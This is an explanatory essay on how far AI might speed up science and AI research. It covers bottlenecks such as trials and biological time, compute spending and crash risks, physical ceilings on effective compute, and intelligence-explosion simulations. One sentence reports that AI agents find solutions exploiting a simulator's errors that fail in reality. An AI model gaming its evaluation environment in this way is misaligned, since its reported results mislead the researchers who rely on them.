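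None of these measures is reliable alone. One based on citations doesn't count AlphaFold as a breakthrough, although its developers won a Nobel Prize for using it to predict the shapes of proteins. Together, the measures suggest that the number of papers does not limit progress. Sceptics therefore worry that AI will help scientists write more papers, and give reviewers more work, without helping science much. AI could also keep scientists working within a mistaken theory. Before geologists understood that continents move, some explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and more papers on cooling would not have led them to the right answer.

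Many delays come from how people organise research. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours per round. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. AI could shorten these waits, but only if journals and ethics committees changed how they work. Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, who all thought the time scientists need to adopt new tools would limit acceleration at least moderately.

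The historical record is a reason not to measure progress by counting papers, but it is weaker evidence about Amodei's prediction, which depends on better ideas rather than more of them. Some of the sceptics also reject the explanation that science has slowed because the easy discoveries have already been made. They point out that people thought physics was nearly complete in the 1890s, just before relativity and quantum theory. If poor organisation has slowed science, people could fix it, and AI might then achieve more than the record suggests.

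### What AI has shortened so far

The largest reported speedups are in work that needs no laboratory. An OpenAI team divided the analysis of a dataset on gene disruptions in the mouse brain among thousands of AI agents, which also searched the literature and proposed explanations. The team estimated that the same work would have taken people months to a year. The agents produced a list of leads that biologists still have to test. Another system, BioResearcher, reportedly completed entire computer-based research projects in about eight hours, compared with the usual 7 to 14 weeks.

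Automated laboratories have had more mixed results. In the studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed, one robotic system made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a speedup of 1.7x. Another ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. But the system handled 16 samples at a time, while the person is assumed to run one experiment at a time, so the individual reactions were not necessarily faster.

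A few systems do shorten the experiment itself. One materials laboratory cut the time for sintering (heating a powder until it becomes solid) from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. Nothing comparable can shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

Speedups for whole projects are much smaller. In one protein-engineering project, AI chose which proteins to make and robots tested them. The project took 6 months, including shipping delays, while similar projects normally take 6 to 12. The researchers thought better planning could cut this to 2 months. A company that runs automated laboratories for customers claims to generate data 90 times as fast, but says the time to publication has only halved.

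Drug discovery shows the same pattern. *AI Meets IPF* describes rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease, as the first drug to show promising results in a phase 2a trial after AI had found both the biological target and the molecule. Its developer reported taking 18 months, instead of at least five or six years, to get from discovery to a candidate ready for final safety tests. That is more than three times as fast, but if trials and review then take the usual seven years, the whole process is only about 1.5 times as fast.

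Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* reports that another drug, zasocitinib, met its goals in two phase 3 trials. More than half of the patients had clear or almost clear skin by week 16. AI helped find the molecule, but doctors still had to wait 16 weeks for that result.

No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), although this depends on how much AI must contribute for a drug to count as AI-designed. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 drugs developed with AI that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1 and only eight phase 2. These counts are not enough to tell whether AI chooses better drugs, because many of the trials may still be running. If it does, fewer drugs will fail in phases 2 and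 3, but measuring that will take years.

Most of the eight researchers in Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey doubted that the largest speedups would extend to the core of their work. Seven thought a 25-fold speedup of experiments was too high, and seven thought the same of a 100-fold speedup in generating hypotheses. The researchers found large gains more plausible for writing papers and for ethics approvals. The sample is very small, and they answered in 2025, before AI's recent successes in mathematics.

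### Why some fields could go much faster than others

Mathematics has almost none of these waits. An AI system can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and quickly find out whether the proof is valid. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results that include OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean. The Navier–Stokes result needed no laboratory, though Tomašev and colleagues note that it took many AI agents and a lot of computing power.

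No one has measured how much faster mathematics is now advancing. The number of proofs, like the number of papers, is a flawed measure, because a valid proof may not be interesting or useful, and people need time to understand the ones that are. Still, no fixed waiting period prevents mathematics from making ten years of progress in one.

Materials science is somewhere in the middle. AI can predict millions of new crystal structures, but a laboratory has to make a material to confirm its properties. Robots can do much of this work, and many steps take minutes or hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite projections that automated laboratories could discover materials and molecules 10 to 100 times faster. Later stages would take longer. Some candidate battery materials are explosive or toxic, and others need scarce elements.

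Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that AI agents "cannot accelerate biological time". Treatments for cancer, dementia and other chronic diseases need years of follow-up. A new drought-resistant crop has to grow through at least one season in several climates. Particle physicists may have to wait for a new machine before they can test a theory. Research on ecosystems and the climate is further limited because there is only one planet, and a failed intervention could do permanent damage.

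MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these differences but argue that slow fields needn't hold down the average. If four fields count equally, and one advances at 37x while the other three stay at 1x, the average is 10x. A decade could then bring a century of technological progress even if medicine advanced no faster than it does now. But the average depends on how much each field counts, and there is no agreed way to decide that. A fast field may also eventually need results from a slow one.

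Research in a field can speed up if its experiments become cheaper or if simulations replace them. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has doubled about every nine years. Tomašev and colleagues expect simulations to be most useful for filtering out bad ideas before real tests. They warn that AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's errors but fail in reality. An accurate simulation of human biology could remove many of the delays in medicine, but researchers would need data from slow experiments to build and validate it.

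## Could money, chips or electricity run out first?

Spending on AI has grown much faster than any budget can grow for long. If AI progress depends on that growth, it could plateau because money runs short, even if there are still plenty of ideas to find.

### How much AI progress depends on growing budgets

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how training compute affects METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use nearly the same software but different amounts of training compute. Doubling the compute made the time horizon about 37% longer.

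Time horizons grew too fast for compute alone to explain. To account for the rest, software must have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, which is close to the usual estimate of threefold. The 95% interval is wide, from about twofold to 37-fold. At the central estimate, software contributed a little under half of the growth.

But that contribution also depends on spending, because companies use chips to develop better software. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that experiment compute is the only input to software research. If growth is counted in doublings per year, their model is:

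growth of software efficiency = r × growth of experiment compute

growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. If the model also includes human researchers, and their number keeps growing at its old rate, the growth of time horizons slows by about 45% instead of 50%.

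The paper applies this to OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, under which its computing power grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then be able to do month-long tasks half of the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than the old trend implies. These dates are probably too late, because the paper assumes that time horizons double every seven months and they have recently grown faster. But the delays could be longer than estimated, because the largest models in the two families gained less from extra compute. If that pattern is real, week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

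The model assumes that extra researchers have no effect, which is the strictest form of the compute bottleneck. It therefore cannot show whether AI researchers could make up for slower spending.

A shortage of compute may also slow software progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains depended on scale, and they warn that limits on compute would make such gains harder to discover as well as to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case where better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them, so AI stops improving soon after compute stops growing. However, companies with a lasting shortage of compute might develop methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories do today.

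### How fast spending is growing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of this goes on data centres and the chips inside them. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that spending by nine large American and Chinese companies will rise by 106% to $957 billion in 2026, then by 60% to over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

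Profits no longer cover the cost of AI investment. Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google went from a surplus of $24.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to a deficit of $9.1 billion a year later. Companies have borrowed heavily to fill the gap. HeadTopics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects* puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion.

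The four companies' 2026 spending is about 77% higher than in 2025. The table shows what would happen if $725 billion kept growing at that rate. It assumes that world output is $124 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation, and that a quarter of output goes into investment of all kinds.

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output | Share of world investment |
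|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | 2% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% | 7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.7% | 19% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 13% | 54% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 38% | 152% |

By 2034 the four companies would be spending more than the whole world invests, which is impossible. The 2030 figure is possible but would require an enormous shift of money and workers into data centres. Forecasters expect much less. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports a June projection that the same four companies and Oracle will spend nearly $1.6 trillion in total in 2030. That implies growth of only 20% a year from 2026, although a later forecast for a larger group of companies comes close to that total in 2027.

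### Why growth may slow before 2030

Each step forward in AI has needed a much larger increase in compute than the last. Toby Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a language model's remaining prediction error takes about a million times as much compute. AI companies have already done this once, and he doubts they could do it more than one more time. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he predicted that extra compute would soon contribute roughly half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He does not rule out that a new way of using compute will restore the old pace, as has happened before.

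Construction times also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company has to wait for computing power at different levels of investment:

| What the company needs | Approximate investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
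| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors usually wait to see whether one generation of AI pays before they fund a much larger one, so longer construction times also delay funding decisions. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would move the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. But some companies build much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. AI might also shorten the wait by helping to design chips and factories.

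Electricity shortages are already delaying data centres. In 2026, developers delayed, withdrew or failed to win approval for at least 47 large American data-centre projects, according to a count cited in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). The causes included a lack of power, slow permits and difficulty raising money. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that in the third quarter developers halted about $64 billion of planned investment. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

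Chip supply is still growing quickly, at least measured in dollars. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, more than double that of a year earlier (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Higher prices could explain part of the increase.

### Could AI pay for its own growth?

OpenAI has argued that better models attract more customers, whose payments buy more compute, which produces better models. It published graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubts that the extra compute caused the extra revenue. He thinks it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

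OpenAI's growth has since faltered. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The company has agreed to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

Anthropic has done much better. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, more than its total revenue through the end of 2025, and it made an operating profit of $974 million, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year came mostly from revaluing its convertible debt and similar instruments, not from spending.

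At these rates the two companies take in roughly $100 billion a year, about a seventh of what the four largest investors are spending. That leaves out what the investors earn from their own AI products and from other customers, and Anthropic has probably grown since June. But to pay for $7 trillion of investment in 2030, AI companies would have to earn about that much each year, even though competition between them pushes down the price of the work their models do. Wages make up about half of world output, so $7 trillion would be close to a tenth of all wages by then. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding cannot support the current pace beyond about 2029, and that it would then take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in training compute.

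Progress would continue even if spending stopped rising as a share of the economy. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that software would still improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years, a little over half the recent pace. This assumes that software research doesn't slow down when compute grows more slowly. In Whitfill and his co-authors' model, with r just below 1, software would improve only about 1.4-fold a year, and effective compute would take three and a half years to grow tenfold.

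AI researchers could change this calculation. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, then for overall progress to run at 10 times its previous pace for a year, software must improve about 22 times as fast as before. If compute stops growing, software must improve only slightly faster, about 24 times as fast as before. At such speeds almost all of the progress comes from software, so the extra chips a company can buy within a year make little direct difference.

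Limits on money, chips or electricity could still determine whether the acceleration happens at all. Spending may slow before AI systems are good enough to take over research, and the wait for such systems could then be much longer. Slower growth in experiment compute also lowers r, which makes the feedback loop more likely to fade. Money matters most in the years before full automation, because a fast acceleration that had already begun could run mostly on existing chips.

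### What an investment crash would stop

In November 2026 the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Nvidia's shares were 48% below their peak for the year, according to Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026). The article explains that a fall in share prices could spread because companies would find it harder to raise money and would postpone data centres, so their suppliers would earn and invest less too.

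So far the financial strain is greatest among companies that borrow to build data centres. The yield on some bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The largest technology companies can still borrow cheaply. Demand for AI also remains strong, and Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) attributes the slowdown in construction to borrowing costs and a shortage of power.

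The chips, data centres and trained models would still exist after a crash. If their owner went bankrupt, creditors would probably sell them, and surviving companies could buy computing power more cheaply. When telecommunications companies went bankrupt after the dot-com boom, their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and carried later internet traffic. Chips become obsolete much sooner than cables, so a buyer would have only a few years to use them.

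If investment fell, unfinished data centres, orders for new chips and the largest training runs would be most at risk. Smaller companies that depend on new funding might have to stop research entirely. Croucher argues that AI can thrive even if many of its investors lose money. This is plausible for existing technology, but progress that depends on ever larger training runs is more vulnerable.

Even so, only a very deep crash would stop computing power from growing. If the four companies follow their plans for the rest of 2026, they will have spent about $1.4 trillion since the start of 2024. Spending half as much in 2027 as in 2026 would still add about a quarter to that total, and newer chips do more computing per dollar.

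Earlier crashes reduced research spending much less than they reduced share prices. American companies cut research spending by about 4% in 2002, after the dot-com crash, and by a few percent in the recession of 2009. During the Great Depression, the number of scientists and engineers in American industrial laboratories grew. A single field can suffer far more when funders lose faith in it, as AI did in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s. An ordinary recession would therefore probably delay an acceleration by a few years at most, while a loss of confidence in AI could delay it longer.

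### Who would pay for faster science?

Most of this investment goes to computing, and little of it pays for laboratories or clinical trials, for which public funding grows slowly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has a budget of about $48 billion a year. The budget's fastest growth in recent decades was a doubling between 1998 and 2003. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about 17 years. The world spends roughly 2.5% of its output on research and development, so spending ten times as much would use about a quarter of that output.

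Science could become ten times as productive without ten times the money, because AI would make some of the work much cheaper. Suppose half of a laboratory's budget pays for thinking and writing, and half pays for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and writing almost free, running ten times as many experiments would cost about five times the old budget. If experiments had instead taken only a tenth of the budget, the laboratory could run ten times as many for about the old budget. Once thinking and writing are cheap, the amount of research a funder can buy depends largely on the price of experiments.

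Clinical trials are among the most expensive experiments. If each approved drug requires roughly 5,300 volunteers at $40,000 each, trials cost about $210 million per approval. The United States approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so their trials would cost about $11 billion, and trials for ten times as many drugs would cost about $106 billion. That is more than twice the NIH's budget, but about a seventh of what the four technology companies are spending in 2026. If AI chose only drugs that succeed, the $106 billion would fall to about $42 billion.

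So the world could afford ten times as many trials, though the NIH could not pay for them with its current budget. Drug companies already spend more than $106 billion a year on research, but they would fund the extra trials only if they expected enough sales to justify them. Those sales depend on whether patients, insurers and governments would pay for ten times as many new drugs each year. A treatment that prevents expensive illness could save enough money to cover its price, but a slightly better version of an existing drug might never earn back the cost of its trial.

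## How high is the ceiling, and how fast could research go below it?

Even if research never ran short of ideas, experiments or money, AI would still run into physical limits. No program running on a pocket calculator could match a top human expert, so each level of ability must require some minimum amount of computation. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for most computing, and the energy available to run chips is limited. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that before reaching these limits, effective compute could grow by about 13 orders of magnitude from better software, 6 from better chip technology and 5 from making more chips on Earth. Forethought's essay on the three types of intelligence explosion also gives 13 for software in its summary, but uses 12 in its main text.

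### The limits on chips

The limit for chip technology comes from Landauer's principle that erasing a bit of information always releases a small amount of heat. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. When a chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps an 8-bit answer, it erases 8 bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. Davidson and colleagues round this to 10 bits per operation, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, so they could become about three million times as efficient, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

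Only about a 200-fold gain seems possible with the current way of making chips. The rest would need new kinds of hardware. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, but the estimate doesn't depend on it.

Energy limits the number of chips. When Davidson and colleagues made their estimate, AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, a share they think could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow AI to use 300,000 times as much energy, or a little over five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude. This is the most certain of the three limits because the sun's output is well known, although people might not want to give AI a large share of the sunlight that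 reaches the ground.

### How much better could software get?

The software estimate starts from human learning. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, then thirty years of life, or about a billion seconds, take 10^24 operations. Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI system to match top human experts will need 10^29 operations of training. Software would then have to become 100,000 times as efficient, a gain of five orders of magnitude, to learn as efficiently as a person. The other seven or eight orders of magnitude in the estimate are room to learn more efficiently than people do.

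Most of that room comes from data. Under a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number in it. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, if it takes in one per second. If the rule applied to brains, the brain would need about two million times more data than it gets, and a smaller system trained on more data could match it with about 30,000 times less computation. Nobody knows whether the rule does apply, so Forethought puts the possible gain anywhere between tenfold and 100,000-fold.

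People also spend only a fraction of their lives learning things useful for AI research, and much of the material they learn from is badly explained. Forethought adds gains of at least 3- to 10-fold for the first problem and 3- to 300-fold for the second. It adds further gains because brains must satisfy biological constraints and people must coordinate through language. It allows 3- to 30-fold for fundamentally better learning algorithms.

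These figures are mostly guesses. In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's paper, Tom Davidson said he had asked various people how much each improvement might be worth and had others review the answers. He called the allowance for better learning algorithms "especially ungrounded".

Forethought first estimated the total gains from learning beyond the human level at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. It later lowered the top of the range to 10, because 12 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. This would explain why it has published two totals for software, 13 and then 12 orders of magnitude, since the midpoint of the range falls from 8 to 7.

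Other models assume much less room. Epoch AI's economic model GATE caps gains in software efficiency at a factor of 10,000 by default, or four orders of magnitude, including any progress before full automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this cap far too low.

### Faster progress uses up the room sooner

The distance to the ceiling limits how long a given speedup can last, because each year of progress at the recent pace uses one order of magnitude:

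orders of magnitude used = speedup × number of years it lasts

| Speedup of overall AI progress | Used in one month | Used in four months | Used in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 10x | 0.8 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 30x | 2.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 100x | 8.3 | 33 | 100 |

With 12 orders of magnitude of room, software alone could support a 10x speedup for a little over a year, or a 30x speedup for almost five months. It could not support 30x for a full year, however strong the feedback loop. That would take all three kinds of progress on Earth, which add up to about 23 orders of magnitude, plus nearly all of the sun's energy.

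These figures are for AI progress as a whole. If software supplied half of recent progress, software research running at 30x its own earlier pace would use only 15 orders of magnitude in a year, which is near the top of Forethought's range but still within it.

Effective compute might also stop being a good measure of progress. Forethought thinks 30 years of AI progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or, more plausibly, a new paradigm that makes AI much better without a large increase in effective compute. The limit also applies only to AI itself, so mathematics or medicine could continue to advance quickly with the help of AI systems that had stopped improving.

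### Simulating the whole explosion

In each run of their simulation for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden randomly pick an initial jump between 2x and 32x, returns to research (r) between 0.4 and 3.6, and a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. The ceiling is slightly closer than in the earlier estimates, mainly because Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated AI researchers take 10^28 operations to train instead of 10^29. They hold computing power fixed throughout.

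With the middle values, software research jumps to 8x its old pace, r starts at 1.2, and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away. In the model, a year of overall AI progress equals eight software doublings, because software doubled four times a year and supplied half the progress. The ceiling is therefore 88 doublings away. Each doubling lowers r slightly, so research speeds up for only about 15 doublings. Its pace peaks at just under 11x after nearly five months and returns to 8x after about nine. Software doubles roughly 35 times in the first year, equivalent to a little over four years of overall AI progress.

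Across all the runs, the results are:

| Overall AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The first ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came three years after that. Forethought uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what six years of progress might do. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, might end up with 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would also be far more capable than any human researcher.

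Ten years of progress in one year is much less likely than three. It requires a ceiling at least ten orders of magnitude away, which only about half of the runs have, and r must stay high until software gets close to that ceiling. Three years of progress in one is possible with any ceiling in the range.

The simulation is conservative because it holds computing power fixed. In the discussion on LessWrong, Davidson estimated that tripling computing power might make the later part of the explosion two or three times as fast, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. But it would add little to the total, perhaps yielding eleven years of progress in a year instead of ten, because progress slows quickly once r is below 1.

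Forethought also tested whether training new models would slow progress. In this version, a company has to use some of its software improvements to shorten training runs, so that they keep up with the rest of the research. The pace of progress now doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. The results barely change, with a 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of at least ten.

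Another version builds up to full automation over five years instead of starting with a sudden jump. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32% because the inputs also changed. This version begins with less advanced software, so Forethought raised the middle value of r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. Davidson says the gradual version would be slower with the original inputs.

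### Is the range for the ceiling too narrow?

Readers on LessWrong objected that the simulation looked more precise than its inputs justified. One asked why better learning algorithms should give at most a 30-fold gain, rather than 300-fold or three million-fold, since known physics barely limits the answer. Another added up the paper's upper estimates for learning beyond the human level and got 14 orders of magnitude, though Forethought had written 12 and used 10.

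Davidson accepted the correction and reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16, which allowed for some of the individual estimates being too low. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. He thought 16 was a reasonable limit to use, though it seemed too high to him.

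He also defended having a model at all. The simulation is only a few lines of code, and writing it down lets other people change the inputs and see what happens. But he agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty about the ceiling. Forethought added warnings about guesswork to the paper, and he removed the word "exactly" from its description of how dramatic the explosion would be.

History is of limited help in choosing a range. Forethought originally doubted very large gains because Epoch AI had not confidently identified improvements in training efficiency much larger than 100-fold. These improvements reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed ability. A reader replied that there may be far more room to increase the ability reached with the same computing power, and Davidson conceded that this weakened his argument. The reader also pointed out that the cost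 of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

That example shows that technologies can improve enormously, but the improvement took 36 years and started from a very primitive level. It is weak evidence about whether software could improve as much after AI systems match human researchers. The forecast of three years of progress in one year depends little on the answer, because even Forethought's lowest ceiling allows six years. The answer matters more for the forecast of ten years of progress, which would be higher with a wider range of possible ceilings.

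### Could research go 100 or even 2,000 times as fast?

Forethought puts the theoretical maximum for the peak speed of AI progress at about 100 times the recent pace. At the recent pace, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. If it doubled every day, the same growth would take ten days, which is about 100 times as fast.

Forethought gives two reasons why daily doublings might be possible. First, developers can test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and selected improvements of this kind have helped as much as having 5 to 30 times more computing power would. Second, hardware might be able to double quickly, because fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days, so physical systems can copy themselves that fast.

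Neither example shows that such a pace could last. A 30-fold improvement is about five doublings, so at one a day it would take less than a week. Developers would then have to wait for new models to finish training. A fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and making chips with that ability might take longer. Even if daily doublings continued, software would use up 12 orders of magnitude of improvement in 40 days. The speedup would then average about 12x over the year, despite peaking at 100x.

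Kokotajlo and Lifland give much higher figures in their takeoff forecast for AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. They divide the path into four milestones and estimate how much AI would speed up software research at each one. They also estimate how long unaided people would need to reach the next milestone, and how long it would take with AI:

| Milestone | Speedup | Time to the next milestone without AI | Time with AI |
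|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | 2 months |
| Superintelligence at every intellectual task | 2,000x | – | – |

The times are middle estimates with very wide ranges. For the step estimated to take unaided people 95 years, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher.

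The 19 years come from a rule that each doubling of the total research done so far improves AI by the same factor. Suppose people have done ten years' worth of research by the time AI matches a typical researcher at a leading company, and need five more to make it match the best. Total research then grows 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next step as twice as large, so total research must grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. This takes it from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19.

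The 250x speedup rests on a survey of eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They typically estimated that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers chose experiments as well as its best researcher, rather than its median one. Two steps of that size multiply progress by about ten, which turns 25x into 250x. Kokotajlo and Lifland then assume a further factor of eight for the last milestone. They are extrapolating from opinions about differences between human researchers to abilities well beyond those of the best researcher anyone has worked with.

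Much of the difference from Forethought's 100x comes from the choice of baseline. Forethought compares AI progress with its recent pace, while Kokotajlo and Lifland compare it with what people without AI could do at the same point, when ideas have become much harder to find. Under their rule, a fixed team's progress slows in proportion to the total research already done, which rises from about 15 years to about 129 between the second milestone and the last. People without AI would then progress nearly nine times more slowly at the last milestone than at the second, so a 2,000x speedup over their pace at the last is about 230x their pace at the second.

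The gap narrows further if both forecasts use the same units. Forethought roughly converted the AI 2027 forecast into years of overall AI progress and got six years of progress in the first eight months and ten years in 13 months. That averages about 9x, even though AI 2027's milestones have speedups of up to 2,000x. Forethought's simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion at least that fast.

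Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree with Forethought about how much it matters when AI becomes cleverer and not just cheaper. Their middle estimate implies an r of about 4, compared with Forethought's 1.2. They think Forethought underrates new abilities that no amount of extra work could replace. For example, Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. But this example doesn't show how large the correction for ability should be.

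The AI 2027 scenario reaches a speedup of one million by 2035. The number is partly a stand-in for discoveries that unaided people would never make, for which the speedup would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they put little effort into it and that 1,000x would barely change their story. They don't mean that effective compute would grow a million times faster, which would use up 12 orders of magnitude in about six minutes.

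### What could follow a software plateau

Even if software progress slows down, AI progress as a whole could later accelerate again. AI can also design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more of them. Forethought treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops:

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room in orders of magnitude |
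|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 on Earth |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build at least twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't become too scarce. If the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles. Since the loops would run together, Forethought gives a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three. These odds leave out regulation and conflict.

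AI companies will probably automate software research first, because they can do all of it on computers and already have access to their own researchers' work. Chip design also happens on computers, but much of the knowledge belongs to specialists at other companies, who often pass it on in person. New hardware also has to be tested physically. Automating production would require capable robots throughout the supply chain, from mines to chip factories.

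In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. AI systems later take over chip research and production. Progress is fairly slow at first because each improvement has to wait for factories, but it speeds up as robots build more factories and learn to build them faster. In a faster scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude, and the resulting AI systems shorten the hardware delays so much that progress never noticeably slows.

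Better and more numerous chips could add 11 orders of magnitude of progress on Earth, almost as much as software. Using up those 11 orders of magnitude within about a year would take a 10x speedup, and if hardware had to supply all of it, the world's total computing power would have to double roughly every 11 days. Today's chip industry grows nowhere near that fast. At a 3x speedup, they would last nearly four years, and computing power would have to double about every five weeks, which is still extraordinarily fast. A second acceleration could therefore produce about as much progress as the first without ever being as fast. It might also start only after several years of building factories and robots, and until then the pause would be hard to tell from a permanent plateau.

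## How likely is a pandemic, natural disaster or war to stop it?

Pandemics, volcanic eruptions, solar storms and wars could interrupt research whether or not AI speeds it up. The risk depends on how often they happen and on how long the research takes:

chance of interruption = 1 − exp(−hazard rate × years)

Here exp is the exponential function. At a hazard rate of 4% a year, the chance of an interruption is about 4% over one year, 18% over five and 55% over twenty. The length of the wait matters as much as the hazard rate, because twenty years at 1% a year carry the same risk as five years at 4%. The wait includes the years before AI systems can take over research as well as the acceleration itself. If the hazard rate changes over time, the formula uses the sum of the yearly rates. Ten years at 1% and ten at 4% add up to 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of an interruption.

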